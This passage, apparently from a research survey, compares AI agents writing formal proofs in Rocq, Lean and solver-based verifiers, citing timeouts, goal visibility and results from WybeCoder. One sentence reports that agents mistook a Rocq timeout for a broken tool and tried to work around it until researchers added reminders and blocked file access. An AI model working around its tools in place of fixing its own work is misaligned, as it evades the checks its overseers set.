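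Based on their work with VST, Shlyakhtun and colleagues agree that explicit goals guide repair better than solver timeouts do. But Rocq can time out too, and their agents sometimes mistook a timeout for a broken tool and tried to work around it. After the researchers added an automatic reminder that the proof itself was the problem, agents usually replaced a broad automatic tactic with a more specific one. Some goals were more than 100,000 lines long when written out in full, so the researchers blocked agents from opening the files containing them.

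Lean also displays the remaining goals, yet models did worst with Lean in both benchmarks. In Bursuc and colleagues' setup, models saw the goals at most five times per task, so they had little chance to use them. Even with helpful feedback, models still have to write the proof steps. A direct test of whether seeing the goals helps would keep Rocq and the contracts fixed, hide the goals in half of the runs and compare the success rates.

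Solver-based tools give less informative failures, but they fill in most of the proof steps and usually check them quickly, whereas checking a single liblzma proof file could take hours and up to 20 GB of memory. Solver failures can also provide more information than a timeout. ExVerus, for example, used counterexamples to repair invariants.

*WybeCoder* (2026) combines automatic solvers with interactive proofs in Lean. In results from March 2026, this combination raised the success rate on Verina from 15% to 55% when the agent had a small budget.
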